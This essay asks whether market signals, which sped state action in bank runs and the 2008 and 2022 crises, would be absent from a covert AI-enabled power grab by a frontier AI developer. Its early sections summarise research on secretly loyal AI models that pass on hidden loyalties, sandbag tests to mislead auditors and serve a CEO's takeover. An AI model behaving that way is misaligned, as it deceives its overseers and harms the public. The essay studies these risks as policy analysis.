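# Market Signals as Triggers for State Action, and Their Absence in a Covert Power Grab by an AI Developer

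## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments often learn of a financial crisis from markets. Depositors pull out their money, a share price collapses, or a firm fails to pay a counterparty (the other side of a financial contract). A market signal is any such change in prices, withdrawals or payments that outsiders can see and that reveals something about a firm. These signals make the trouble public and usually leave officials very little time. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank in California suffered a run, in which many creditors withdraw at once because each fears coming last and getting nothing. Within days, on a Sunday, the US finance ministry, central bank and deposit insurer promised in a joint statement that depositors could have all their money the next morning (Treasury, Fed, and FDIC, 2023). The promise also covered uninsured depositors, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘Systemic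 risk exception’ invoked to fully protect all Silicon Valley Bank depositors* (2023).

A very different emergency could occur at a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. A few people at the top might train the company's systems to serve them in secret, and plan to use those systems later to take control of a government. No one would withdraw deposits in response, customers would still get their product, and lenders would still get their interest. It is far from obvious that a government would respond to such a plot as quickly as to a run, or that the history of financial crises is much of a guide.

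### What a power grab at an AI developer would involve

80,000 Hours, a group that researches which problems people should work on, warns in its profile *AI-enabled power grabs* that those who create or control advanced AI might use it to take over whole economies, militaries and governments. A covert power grab is a narrower case, in which a few insiders try to gain illegitimate control over a state or society while hiding the attempt.

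In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this might happen. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper argues that AI systems that outdo the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking would bring three new risk factors for coups.

One is singular loyalty. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. An AI workforce that replaced them could answer to one person. In the paper's scenario, a company replaces senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management turns them down because limits would hurt productivity. Planting a hidden loyalty in the next model may not be illegal, so the AI would do it on request.

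The next risk factor is secret loyalty, a disposition trained into an AI system to serve a particular person or group without showing it. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a chief executive needs to train a secret loyalty into only one generation. That generation can pass it to the next, and so on until some descendant is running military equipment. According to the paper, no one could easily have trained a secret loyalty into a prominent system in April 2025, because the deception that developers could then train was basic and easy to discover. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson pointed to a loose precedent, an Anthropic experiment with a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024.

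Another factor is exclusive access to the capabilities that help with seizing power, since rivals could keep each other in check if everybody had them. Few organisations can afford to build frontier systems, and their executives may get to use models that most of the staff never touch. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who siphoned off 1% of the computing power behind such a system could have the equivalent of a million smart, hard-working people plotting for him.

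The risk factors also strengthen one another. Openly obedient AI engineers are the obvious tool for inserting secret loyalties, which an outside auditor with weaker AI may be unable to find. The insiders can instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate it. Automation also makes a plot harder to detect, because far fewer people are involved who could reveal it. Forethought points out that anyone who tried to raise a private army today would need many people over a long period, and somebody would notice and stop it.

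The same authors worry about presidents and generals as well as executives. Reaction speed is easier to analyze when the plotters are company insiders, because the state is then the intended victim and has every reason to respond. If the head of state is the plotter, it makes little sense to ask how fast the state would stop him. In both cases, the reasoning rests on mechanisms and invented scenarios, and there is no past AI-enabled coup to check it against.

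### Why financial crises might mislead

It is tempting to think that a government able to rescue a banking system over a weekend could deal with a rogue AI company about as fast. The argument against that inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States act fast in financial crises.
2. Market signals cause much of that speed.
3. A covert power grab at an AI developer would produce few of those signals, or none.
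4. So financial crises make states look faster than they would be against a covert power grab.

The conclusion is only that a state would be slower to catch the plotters than it was to act on the bank. It doesn't specify a number of days or months, so the state could still catch the plotters fairly quickly.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that market signals cause the speed. In March 2023, officials had the run to alert them, but they also had a procedure Congress had already written, the "systemic risk exception". Under it, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve made a recommendation, and the Treasury Secretary approved the guarantee after consulting the President. If this kind of preparation explains most of the speed, then the main things missing in an AI emergency are a statute and a practised agency, which a legislature can supply in advance. If the run explains most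 of it, a statute will not help much until somebody notices a reason to use it. Probably both mattered, and the argument requires only that the signals account for a good share of the speed.

The claim that a covert plot would produce no market signals could also be wrong, for instance if the plotters needed so much money or so many chips that investors noticed.

The argument also has a logical gap. All three premises could be true and the conclusion still false if something else alerted the state as market signals do with banks. An audit result or a whistleblower's disclosure is a non-market alarm, meaning that it alerts the state without any change in prices. Where these alarms work as well as a bank run does, states would lose nothing from the absence of market signals. The argument therefore depends on the unstated assumption that they work less well, which needs its own evidence.

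### The four stages of reaction time

"Fast" is too vague a word to carry all this. Reaction time is the time from the start of a harmful act to effective state action, and it has four parts:

reaction time = detection + attribution + decision + execution

Detection ends when someone able to alert the state notices that something is wrong. Attribution establishes what is happening and who is responsible, well enough to justify action. In the decision stage, officials with the authority to act choose what to do, and in the execution stage, other people carry out that choice until it takes effect. The stages can overlap, since lawyers may draft an order while investigators are still working, so the sum of their lengths is an upper bound on the total time. The state responds in time if that total is shorter than the time the plotters need to make their position irreversible.

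A bank run helps detection most, because the withdrawals are part of the harm and bank staff and regulators can count them. People usually time the state's response from the start of the run, but a bank's losses can build up long before its depositors become alarmed. The state looks much slower when its response is timed from the first bad investment. A covert power grab has a similar quiet period, and it may never produce a signal as visible as a run.

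A run helps less with attribution. It shows which firm is in trouble but reveals little about what went wrong inside. That is often enough for a bank, because officials can guarantee deposits before anyone has established who mismanaged what. The response to a power grab depends almost entirely on knowing who is responsible. A government that seized a company's computers or arrested its chief executive on a rumour would itself be abusing its power. Davidson expects people to raise the alarm about military AI and to be asked, "Where's your evidence?"

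He told 80,000 Hours that doubters will say the worry is hypothetical while foreign rivals' military build-up is real. By then, the loyalty may have been in the systems for years.

A financial run gives officials a deadline for deciding whether to act. Markets open on Monday, and if officials have not agreed by Sunday night, they have in effect chosen to do nothing. A suspected plot sets no such deadline, so another week of inquiry always looks prudent, and an official who waits faces no visible consequences.

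Execution depends on whether the state has the legal powers, staff and equipment ready, and hardly at all on market signals. This stage could be harder with an AI developer than with a bank. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's military to end up wholly dependent on AI for protection against the others, and warns that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. A government in that position might have to use tools built by the suspects to act against them.

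### Would governments step in anyway?

Some people who write about AI policy think that governments will take control without a market signal to prompt them. They argue that states care about the balance of power, brought nuclear weapons under tight control once they understood them, and will want the same control over AI when they see what it can do. On this view, export controls and emergency powers over industry provide the legal means, and officials could begin informally by asking a company to keep them up to date.

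Events in 2026 gave this view a good deal of support. According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), on 24 February US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the AI developer Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened otherwise to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let the government compel the company to provide its technology. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. According to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, links that announcement to a presidential order in June that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release.

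Ten days after the order, the government acted much more quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that a letter arrived on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from two of the company's models, which Asia Times noted had been out for three days. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both for every customer. The letter gave no specifics, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass method. Later that month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described an OpenAI model that was apparently available only to a small set of US companies, at the government's request.

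This sequence involved nothing like a bank run, so it is evidence against any strong version of the claim that states act quickly only under market pressure. It is weaker evidence about covert plots, because officials were reacting to products that a company had announced and released, and the company obeyed them. Insiders who plant a secret loyalty in an AI model would not announce it, and they would have strong reasons to stall any official response.

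The government's legal authority to act is also less certain than the speed of the June directive suggests. Rozenshtein finds that ambiguities in the Defense Production Act support arguments both for and against that authority, and that the outcome depends on exactly what the government demands. A writer at Just Security argues that courts would immediately block compulsory licensing of models if it had no plausible basis in statute. Conner observed in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that by mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models.

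Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025), contains both the hopeful and the gloomy view. Kastner thinks that "an appropriately concerned government" should be able to stop insiders from making AI systems loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment, where the systems end up with goals that nobody intended. In the story, the government does roughly what the optimists predict. It sees how powerful the technology is and imposes oversight, but by then the CEO has already planted his secret loyalties, and the government fails to notice the plot. The remedies Kastner proposes, early transparency and tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company, have to be in place before AI systems can conceal their goals. One can therefore share his optimism about prevention and still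 expect the state to be far too slow once a plot is under way.

The AI Futures Project team's guesses for the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, given that AI systems do not take over themselves. Kastner adds that the probability would be higher if small groups were included. The scenario depends on some demanding assumptions: developers can give AI systems the goals they want, nobody can reliably check what those goals are, one company has a commanding lead, and its CEO is power-hungry. Kastner concedes that the first two are in tension. On the third, Cotra judged in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other, although Forethought argues that the first company to automate AI research could quickly extend its lead.

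The colleagues' guesses differ by a factor of ten, which suggests how little evidence anyone has. Each guess also combines the chances that a CEO tries to seize power, that the technology lets him, and that the state fails to stop him, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly the state would react.

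## How a bank run sets a deadline for the state

Bank runs are a good case for examining whether market signals make a state act faster. Economists have a clear account of how runs start, and officials had criticized Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) for well over a year before its depositors ran. We can therefore compare how quickly the same government acted on the same bank before and after the run began.

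### Why depositors run

Banks let people withdraw their deposits at any time but put the money into loans and bonds that take years to pay off. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that this mismatch benefits depositors but also leaves a sound bank vulnerable to collapse. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, worked through the model with small numbers.

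Suppose 100 people each deposit $1. The bank puts the $100 into a project that returns $2 per dollar in year 2, but only the original $1 if the bank pulls out in year 1. Twenty-five depositors will need their money in year 1 and the other 75 can wait, but nobody knows in advance who will be in which group. Someone who invested directly would end up with $1 or $2, depending on when they needed the money. The bank instead pays $1.28 to anyone who withdraws in year 1 and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Cautious people prefer this smaller gap even though the average payout is a little lower ($1.68 against $1.75).

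The deal works as long as only those 25 people withdraw early. They take out 25 × $1.28 = $32, and the $68 still in the project doubles to $136. Each of the other 75 people then gets $1.81, so anyone who can wait does better by waiting.

But the bank has no way of telling who really needs the money, so it has to pay $1.28 to anybody who asks. Every early withdrawal uses up $1.28 that would have grown to $2.56. If a fraction *f* of the depositors leave early, each person who stays gets

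2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*)

which shrinks quickly as *f* rises:

| Depositors who leave early | Cash the bank must raise | Later payout to each person who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $51.20 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $76.80 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 79 | $101.12 (the bank has $100) | nothing |

A patient depositor should stay if they expect fewer than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw, and take the $1.28 now if they expect more. The bank pays people in the order they arrive, so in a full run the first 78 get everything it promised them and the rest get almost nothing. Even someone who is sure the project is sound and doesn't need the money this year should hurry to the front of the queue if everyone else is withdrawing.

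So the same bank can survive or collapse, depending on what its depositors expect one another to do. Their beliefs must shift a lot for expected withdrawals to go from 25 to more than 56, and Diamond argues that only something nearly all depositors see, and believe the others have seen, can cause that shift. A newspaper story might do so even if many readers know it is wrong, because they can't be sure that the others know. This kind of run therefore starts from public information, and officials are never the only ones who know about it.

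The model also shows why the state has to act quickly. A government can stop a run by promising to pay every depositor in full, and people believe the promise because governments can tax. If they believe it early enough, the 75 patient depositors leave their money in the bank and the promise costs nothing. If the promise comes after the bank has sold its assets to pay the first people in the queue, the state has to pay the remaining depositors what the bank can't.

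### Sixteen months without a run

SVB looked a lot like the bank in the model. Its customers were mostly technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them, and they talked to one another. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), over 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit at the end of 2022. The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, its paper losses on the bonds it meant to hold to maturity had reached $15.2 billion, nearly as much as its $15.5 billion of equity. Unlike depositors frightened by a false newspaper story, SVB's depositors had real losses to fear, although those losses had existed for months before the run.

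The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB together with California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI). Its examiners noted as early as 2018 that the bank's funding was concentrated and could quickly become volatile. In August 2021 a new, larger team began examining how the bank managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash on demand. On 2 November 2021 the team sent SVB six findings, two of which required immediate attention. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the examiners thought the bank's stress tests were too mild and its assumptions about emergency funding unrealistic.

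The team considered a downgrade that same autumn. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only in May, and supervisors decided they did not yet have enough support to overturn that rating, so they postponed the downgrade and examined the bank again. This produced three further urgent findings, on 31 May 2022, about the board, risk management and internal audit. *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, dates the downgrade to 30 June 2022. Supervisors presented the new ratings to the bank's board on 21 July and sent the formal letter on 17 August.

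In that letter they also announced a memorandum of understanding, an informal and unpublished agreement in which a bank commits itself to repairs. The San Francisco examiners, the supervision staff and the lawyers at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and the California regulator all had to work on the text. They also held it open in case upcoming examinations produced something to add. When the bank failed, 205 days after the letter, the memorandum was still a draft, about to go back to California for another review. The Federal Reserve counted 31 supervisory findings still open that day, including all six liquidity findings from November 2021. The oldest dated from June 2019.

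The warnings grew more specific in the meantime. In the summer of 2022, SVB's own stress test began to show that it would run short of cash. At the end of August, the projected shortfall was roughly $18 billion over 30 days. On 1 December, the supervisory team wrote to senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession and that clients had already moved out a net $49 billion that year. Yet according to the same review, supervisors had only limited concerns about the bank's liquidity in January and February 2023.

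### Four days with one

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, said the same day that it would wind down. SVB's clients began to speculate on social media about whether their bank was solvent. On Thursday they requested withdrawals of about $42 billion within eight hours, nearly a quarter of all deposits (DFPI, 2023). The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday, which would have taken the two-day total to about 85% of deposits.

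SVB owned plenty of bonds that it could in principle have borrowed against, but it had never tested borrowing from the Federal Reserve's emergency window and couldn't move the bonds there quickly enough. Examiners had criticised this part of its planning sixteen months earlier.

GAO gives the sequence that followed:

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 March | In the evening, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC (the federal deposit insurer) begin informal talks about whether SVB's failure could endanger the wider system. |
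| Friday 10 March | California closes SVB at 11:15 a.m. The FDIC takes over, moves the insured deposits to a new bank and lists 24 possible bidders. In the late afternoon it learns that Signature Bank in New York is overdrawn. |
| Saturday 11 March | FDIC and Federal Reserve staff start work on a recommendation to use the systemic risk exception. At 8:15 p.m. the FDIC starts marketing SVB to buyers. |
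| Sunday 12 March | New York closes Signature. The Federal Reserve Board meets at 1:30 p.m. and approves the recommendation, and the FDIC's board does the same shortly after 5:00. The Treasury Secretary signs at 5:56, and the agencies announce the guarantee at 6:15. |
| Monday 13 March | Both banks open for normal business under FDIC control. |

The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lose money. On Friday the FDIC was still following this rule, and it told uninsured depositors that they might get part of their money on Monday. By Sunday it had received only one valid bid for SVB, and that bid failed the cost test. Officials set the rule aside and agreed to cover all depositors a little over two days after the bank closed.

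The FDIC's handling of Signature Bank shows the same contrast within a single agency. Its examiners had criticised the bank's liquidity planning since 2018, and a serious finding from 2019 was still unresolved in March 2023. Managers sometimes reported fixing problems that FDIC staff then tested and found unfixed. The agency nevertheless kept the bank's overall rating at 2, on a scale where 5 is the worst, and tentatively planned tougher action for the second quarter of 2023. On 11 March, with withdrawals under way and a day before the bank failed, it cut the rating straight to 5 and told the bank to expect formal enforcement.

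### What officials had in March that they lacked before

Before 8 March, the supervisors' criticisms of SVB were confidential. Examiners sent their findings to the bank, and even the planned memorandum would not have been public. After the run, nobody in government had to convince a colleague that SVB was in trouble, because its customers, the press and other banks already knew.

Officials also had a number they could not dispute. DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) rests on a single paragraph of facts about the bank's liquidity. SVB ended 9 March with a cash balance of about minus $958 million and failed to settle its payments with the Federal Reserve. The $18 billion shortfall of the previous August was easier to dispute because it came out of a model. SVB's managers described the 30-day gap as merely "operational", and supervisors accepted this. In October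 the managers changed some of the model's assumptions, which reduced the modelled shortfall, and supervisors planned to look into the change during 2023. Even after the run, regulators could disagree about how healthy the bank had been. The California order describes SVB as having been in sound condition until the morning of the run, which is hard to reconcile with paper losses nearly as large as its equity.

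The government had until Monday morning to act. Treasury staff learned over the weekend that depositors were already running on other banks, and on Monday everyone with an uninsured balance would have to decide whether to join them. Supervisors had not faced this kind of pressure before. In May 2022, they gave SVB seven extra months to address one of the urgent findings from the previous November.

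Finally, many people wanted the government to act. Several of SVB's business customers could not pay their staff that week, and some sold their claims on the bank for 90 cents on the dollar to raise the money. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) lists the outsiders who were in touch with the Treasury between Friday and Sunday, among them asset managers, a venture capital trade association and banks that resembled SVB. Nobody could have lobbied for the memorandum like this, because the depositors it would have protected did not know about it.

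The publicity, the overdraft, the deadline and the crowd all came from the same event. When depositors learn at the same moment that their bank may fail, and know that it pays people in the order they arrive, they will produce all four more or less at once. Another kind of emergency might come with only one or two of them.

### How much of the speed came from the run

The two periods also differed in other ways, so dividing sixteen months by four days does not give the effect of a run.

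By March 2023 officials already had the legal power and the staff to respond to a bank run. According to Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), the systemic risk exception dates from 1991, and officials had invoked it five times during the crisis of 2008–09. The FDIC knew how to close a bank on a Friday and reopen it on a Monday. Its examiners were in contact with banks all weekend and could collect current figures on withdrawals. If the government had first needed to pass a law and hire staff, it would not have finished by Sunday evening, even under the pressure of a run.

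The preparation had gaps, however. None of the five earlier uses involved a bank that the FDIC had taken over. SVB had filed its first plan for its own orderly failure only in December 2022, and FDIC staff were still reviewing it and had found that it named no potential buyers. Signature had no plan on file. General powers and experienced people seem to have mattered more than plans for these particular banks.

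Supervisors in 2022 also had powers, though weaker ones. GAO concluded in November 2024 that the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable rules on corporate governance may have delayed more forceful action against SVB, according to regreport.info's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024). The trade publication Banking Dive adds that the Fed already had the statutory authority to issue such a rule but had not done so. Weaker tools may therefore explain part of the difference in pace, but they can't explain most of it, because supervisors also left the tools they did have unused. SVB appears to have been in breach of a binding liquidity rule from the summer of 2022, yet supervisors never ordered it to raise more cash, although the Federal Reserve's review concludes that an immediate order to do so would have been appropriate.

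Bank examiners and their lawyers worked on the memorandum, while the Treasury Secretary and the President took part in the decision on the guarantee. The task was also different, and states may well find it easier to rescue depositors who are asking for help, as the guarantee did, than to restrain managers, as the memorandum would have done.

A defender of the supervisors could also say that they were slow in 2022 because they saw no emergency. That August they agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be under threat, and if they had been right, a careful pace would have been sensible. By the following March far more was at stake, and any competent government would have moved faster. On this account, the government acted quickly because of the danger itself, which happened to take the form of a run.

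Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were calm partly because there was no market signal. The Federal Reserve's review found that they treated the bank's strong profits, and the fact that none of its risks had yet led to losses, as offsetting their worries about its management. This is only one case, but if officials elsewhere do the same, the absence of a market signal removes pressure to act and also gives them what they see as evidence that nothing is wrong.

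The sixteen months may also overstate how slow supervisors usually are. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of SVB's size in 2018, and Federal Reserve staff told the reviewers that they had since felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The pandemic had interrupted examinations, and between 2016 and 2022 the Federal Reserve System's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while bank assets grew by 37%. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the approach to SVB "too deliberative". But GAO had already described the same pattern in earlier banking crises, when regulators often spotted risky practices early but failed to get them corrected before the banks collapsed.

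The case supports a modest version of the claim that market signals make the state act faster. Legal powers and trained staff made it possible to act within days, and the run made officials use them. Of the four stages of reaction time, the run mainly affected the decision, which participants had put off for over a year as each waited for somewhat better evidence. It did less for detection, since examiners had found most of the bank's weaknesses long before.

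It is also unclear whether the fast decision was the better one. The Congressional Research Service warns that broad emergency powers can leave policymakers with "itchy trigger fingers", and notes that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own. GAO thinks the guarantee probably helped to prevent further instability, but can't separate its effect from that of a lending programme the Federal Reserve announced the same evening.

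The run also prompted action too late to save SVB, which was insolvent by the time California closed it. Covering the uninsured deposits at the two banks will cost the FDIC an estimated $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from other banks. The existing early-warning rules did not help because they depend on a bank's capital, and GAO found that both banks had strong capital measures in 2022. GAO wants Congress to require other triggers as well. Acting late was tolerable because money can make up for much of the damage afterwards. Officials replaced the deposits within three days of the bank's closure, and most customers could carry on as before.

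## How failing counterparties and falling prices force decisions

Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank at any time, but banks, insurers and funds that deal with one another agree in advance, by contract, when they may demand money. Those terms can give officials a deadline as strict as the one they faced after the run on SVB, when they had to act before Monday's opening.

Many of these clauses concern collateral, the cash or securities that a firm hands over to limit its counterparty's losses if the firm cannot pay. A collateral call is a demand for more collateral. The contract specifies what permits a call, usually a fall in an asset's value or in the firm's credit rating, and how soon the firm must meet it.

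Suppose an insurer promises to make good any loss on a bond worth $100 million. While its credit rating is high, the insurer has to post collateral only for losses above $10 million. After a downgrade, it must post collateral for the whole loss. When the bond falls to $88 million, the insurer posts $2 million. A month later, a rating agency downgrades the insurer. The bond's price has not moved, but the insurer must now post another $10 million within days. If it has $6 million in cash and nobody will lend it the rest, it will default on the due date, even if the bond would later have recovered.

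People could argue for months about whether the insurer was sound, but after the downgrade, anyone who had read the contract and knew how much cash the insurer had could name the day it would fail.

### AIG, September 2008

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with customers in more than 130 countries. One of its units sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a bond defaults. Its insurance companies also lent securities in return for cash and invested much of it in mortgage bonds. Both businesses lost heavily when the US housing market fell.

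In an August filing, which ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reprints, AIG told investors what a downgrade would cost. A one-step cut would let counterparties call for up to $13.3 billion of collateral and end contracts at a cost of up to $4.6 billion. A second step would add about $1.2 billion of collateral and $0.8 billion for ended contracts, bringing the total to up to about $19.9 billion. On Monday 15 September the three main rating agencies cut AIG's rating by two or three steps at once, and GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011) puts the extra cash AIG then needed at $20 billion.

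The state learned of the danger mainly from AIG itself. On 29 July its chief executive asked Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whether AIG could use the Fed's emergency lending. By the chief executive's account, Geithner thought that giving AIG access would probably cause the crisis the company feared. The chief executive asked again on 9 September and says he got no answer. On 12 September AIG executives explained the company's position at the New York Fed, and Geithner later said this was the first private information the Fed had received that AIG's problems were "potentially fatal". PropertyCasualty360's *Fed Rescues AIG With Bridge Loan Buying Two Years* (2008) cites a Fed official as saying that AIG's managers had named 16 September as the last day to act.

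AIG's own supervisor knew much less. According to *September 2008*, a chapter in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, the Office of Thrift Supervision told the New York Fed in August 2008 that it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash. The office's former director told the commission that as late as September he had "no clue" how much AIG owed on its swaps. State insurance regulators had found losses in AIG's securities lending business in 2007 and told the office about them, but GAO found that neither the state regulators nor the office told the Fed about AIG's problems before the summer of 2008.

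Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, AIG looked for private money and found at least $30 billion. Meanwhile, estimates of what it needed rose from $20–40 billion to $124 billion in the worst case. Fed officials told the company not to be optimistic about an emergency loan.

Early on Monday the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Late that morning Geithner asked two banks to arrange a private loan for AIG and told them that government help was not an option. That night, after the downgrades, he told them the Fed might lend $40 billion if they found the rest. They couldn't. On Tuesday morning Geithner, the Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and the Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson agreed on a conference call that the Fed should lend, and the Federal Reserve Board authorised up to $85 billion. (The FCIC places the Board's decision late on Monday night, but the Fed's announcement,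 which Claims Journal reprinted in *On Sept. 16 at 9:00 PM EDT, the Federal Reserve issued* (2008), dates it to Tuesday.)

AIG got through the afternoon only because a state regulator reluctantly let it take $5 billion out of its life insurance companies. Its directors met at 5 p.m. They disliked the loan's interest rate and the 79.9% stake that the government would take, and executives telephoned the New York Fed to bargain. In a ten-minute call, officials refused to change the terms and gave AIG until 8 p.m. to accept, so that the money could arrive in time to prevent defaults on Wednesday. Ten of the eleven directors voted to accept.

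The firms exposed to AIG were mostly other financial firms. A New York Fed official wrote on 12 September that AIG's risks were concentrated among the largest international banks. A colleague relayed from hedge funds that "every bank and dealer has exposure to them." European banks had bought AIG's swaps partly to hold less capital, and they would have lost that benefit if AIG failed.

The Federal Reserve Board could act without asking Congress or a court. The President fills its seven seats with the Senate's consent, as the appeals court noted in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017). Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Board lend to almost any firm in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the firm could not get adequate credit from banks and offered security that satisfied the Fed. One of AIG's largest shareholders sued over the government's stake in the company. More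 than eight years after the loan, the court held that shareholders had no standing to challenge the stake, according to Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017).

The downgrade determined when officials had to decide, but not what they should do. Over the weekend, Fed staff had compared AIG's past share returns with the market's and concluded that the company was not important to the financial system as a whole. Officials told GAO that Lehman's bankruptcy, which came after that analysis, was a key reason they changed their view. Board officials said that staff never finished a written recommendation on whether to lend. The Congressional Oversight Panel later criticised the rescue as too hasty, and the Treasury replied that there had been only hours to decide. The $85 billion soon proved too little, and the government eventually made $182.3 billion available.

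### UK government bonds, September 2022

In the British case, the collateral calls fell on pension funds that had borrowed to buy UK government bonds (gilts), and no company was failing. Funds that owe pensions decades from now tend to hold long-term gilts because the gilts rise and fall in value with the pensions owed. Many pension funds invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than their investors' money could buy.

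Cunliffe (2022), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained the risk to Parliament with an example of an LDI fund that had borrowed half the value of its gilts, which then fell by about 30%. With £100 of gilts, the sums come out as follows:

| | At the start | After gilts fall 30% | After the fund sells £30 of gilts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilts | £100 | £70 | £40 |
| Borrowing | £50 | £50 | £20 |
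| Cushion (gilts minus borrowing) | £50 | £20 | £20 |
| Gilts per £1 of cushion | £2.00 | £3.50 | £2.00 |

To get back to its original ratio, the fund must either sell £30 of gilts or persuade its investors to put in £15. If it does neither and prices keep falling, the cushion disappears and the banks that lent to it take the gilts. If many funds sell at once, they push the price down further and all have to sell more.

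On Friday 23 September the government announced a growth plan that investors disliked. The price of long-term gilts fell that day, and their yield, the return a new buyer gets, rose by 0.3 percentage points. LDI managers called the Bank of England to raise their first concerns. On Monday the 30-year yield rose another half a percentage point, and the managers warned that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. Andrew Hauser, who ran the Bank's market operations, told MPs that the calls had gone from a courtesy to "shouting on the phone in two days", according to Investment International's *Mini Budget induced LDI crisis was full scale liquidation event*.

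Prices recovered a little on Tuesday morning and then fell sharply. By that evening several managers had told the Bank that, at those prices, multiple funds would soon owe more than they owned and would probably have to start winding up the next morning. Bank staff worked through the night on a plan to buy gilts. The Bank announced the purchases late on Wednesday morning, five days after the government announced its plan, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a full percentage point the same day.

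The Bank's executive made the decision and did not have to wait for Parliament. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the financial system, recommended action that morning, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The Bank was prepared to buy £5 billion a day but bought only £3.7 billion in total in its first six operations. As with a deposit guarantee, much of the effect came from people believing the Bank's promise to buy.

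Cunliffe's account also shows that the Bank had done little with earlier warnings. In 2018 the committee had pointed out the need to monitor borrowing by LDI funds, and it had checked whether large pension schemes could meet the calls from a rise in interest rates of up to one percentage point. In September 2022 the 30-year yield rose by 1.6 points in a few days. Other agencies regulated the schemes and the managers, and most of the funds were based outside the UK. According to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*, Cunliffe told MPs that the Bank had never stress-tested them.

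According to the same article, several industry experts rejected the idea that pension funds might collapse widely. They had a point about the schemes themselves, because pensions due far in the future cost less in today's money when yields rise. Cunliffe accepts that the scheme in his example might have ended up better off. But the LDI fund needed cash by Wednesday morning, and a pension scheme that was richer on paper might still have been unable to send it in time. A collateral call can therefore force the state to act even when those in trouble have not become poorer overall.

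### The US House of Representatives, 29 September to 3 October 2008

A week after the AIG loan, Bernanke asked Congress to let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion buying bad assets from financial firms. Bernanke (2008) told senators that action was "urgently required" and that doing nothing could have very serious consequences. This time no contract set a deadline, and the money needed a majority in both chambers, so no official could act alone.

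On Monday 29 September the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. ABC News' *On the Brink* reports that shares plunged while members were still voting, and that congressional leaders kept the vote open for another 20 to 25 minutes to try to change minds. The Dow Jones index of large US companies lost 777.68 points, at the time its largest one-day fall in points. ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008) puts the Dow's fall at 6.98% and the broader S&P 500's at 8.79%.

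Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, said the markets had "answered the question" of whether Congress could do nothing, the Los Angeles Times' *House rejects historic rescue as markets take a record dive* reported. The House had planned to adjourn for the year but instead arranged to return on Thursday, according to Picayune Item's *Shocking defeat for econ bailout; record stock dip* (2008). On Friday 3 October it passed a version that the Senate had revised. In that day's debate, one member called the vote very difficult, "as it was on Monday", and compared the bill to bitter medicine (Congressional Record, 2008).

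Almost anyone with savings in shares lost money that Monday, so voters as well as banks had a reason to complain. Members could also see the effect of their own vote, because prices began to fall during the count. These two reasons may explain why the drop in prices led members to act even though nobody had a payment due.

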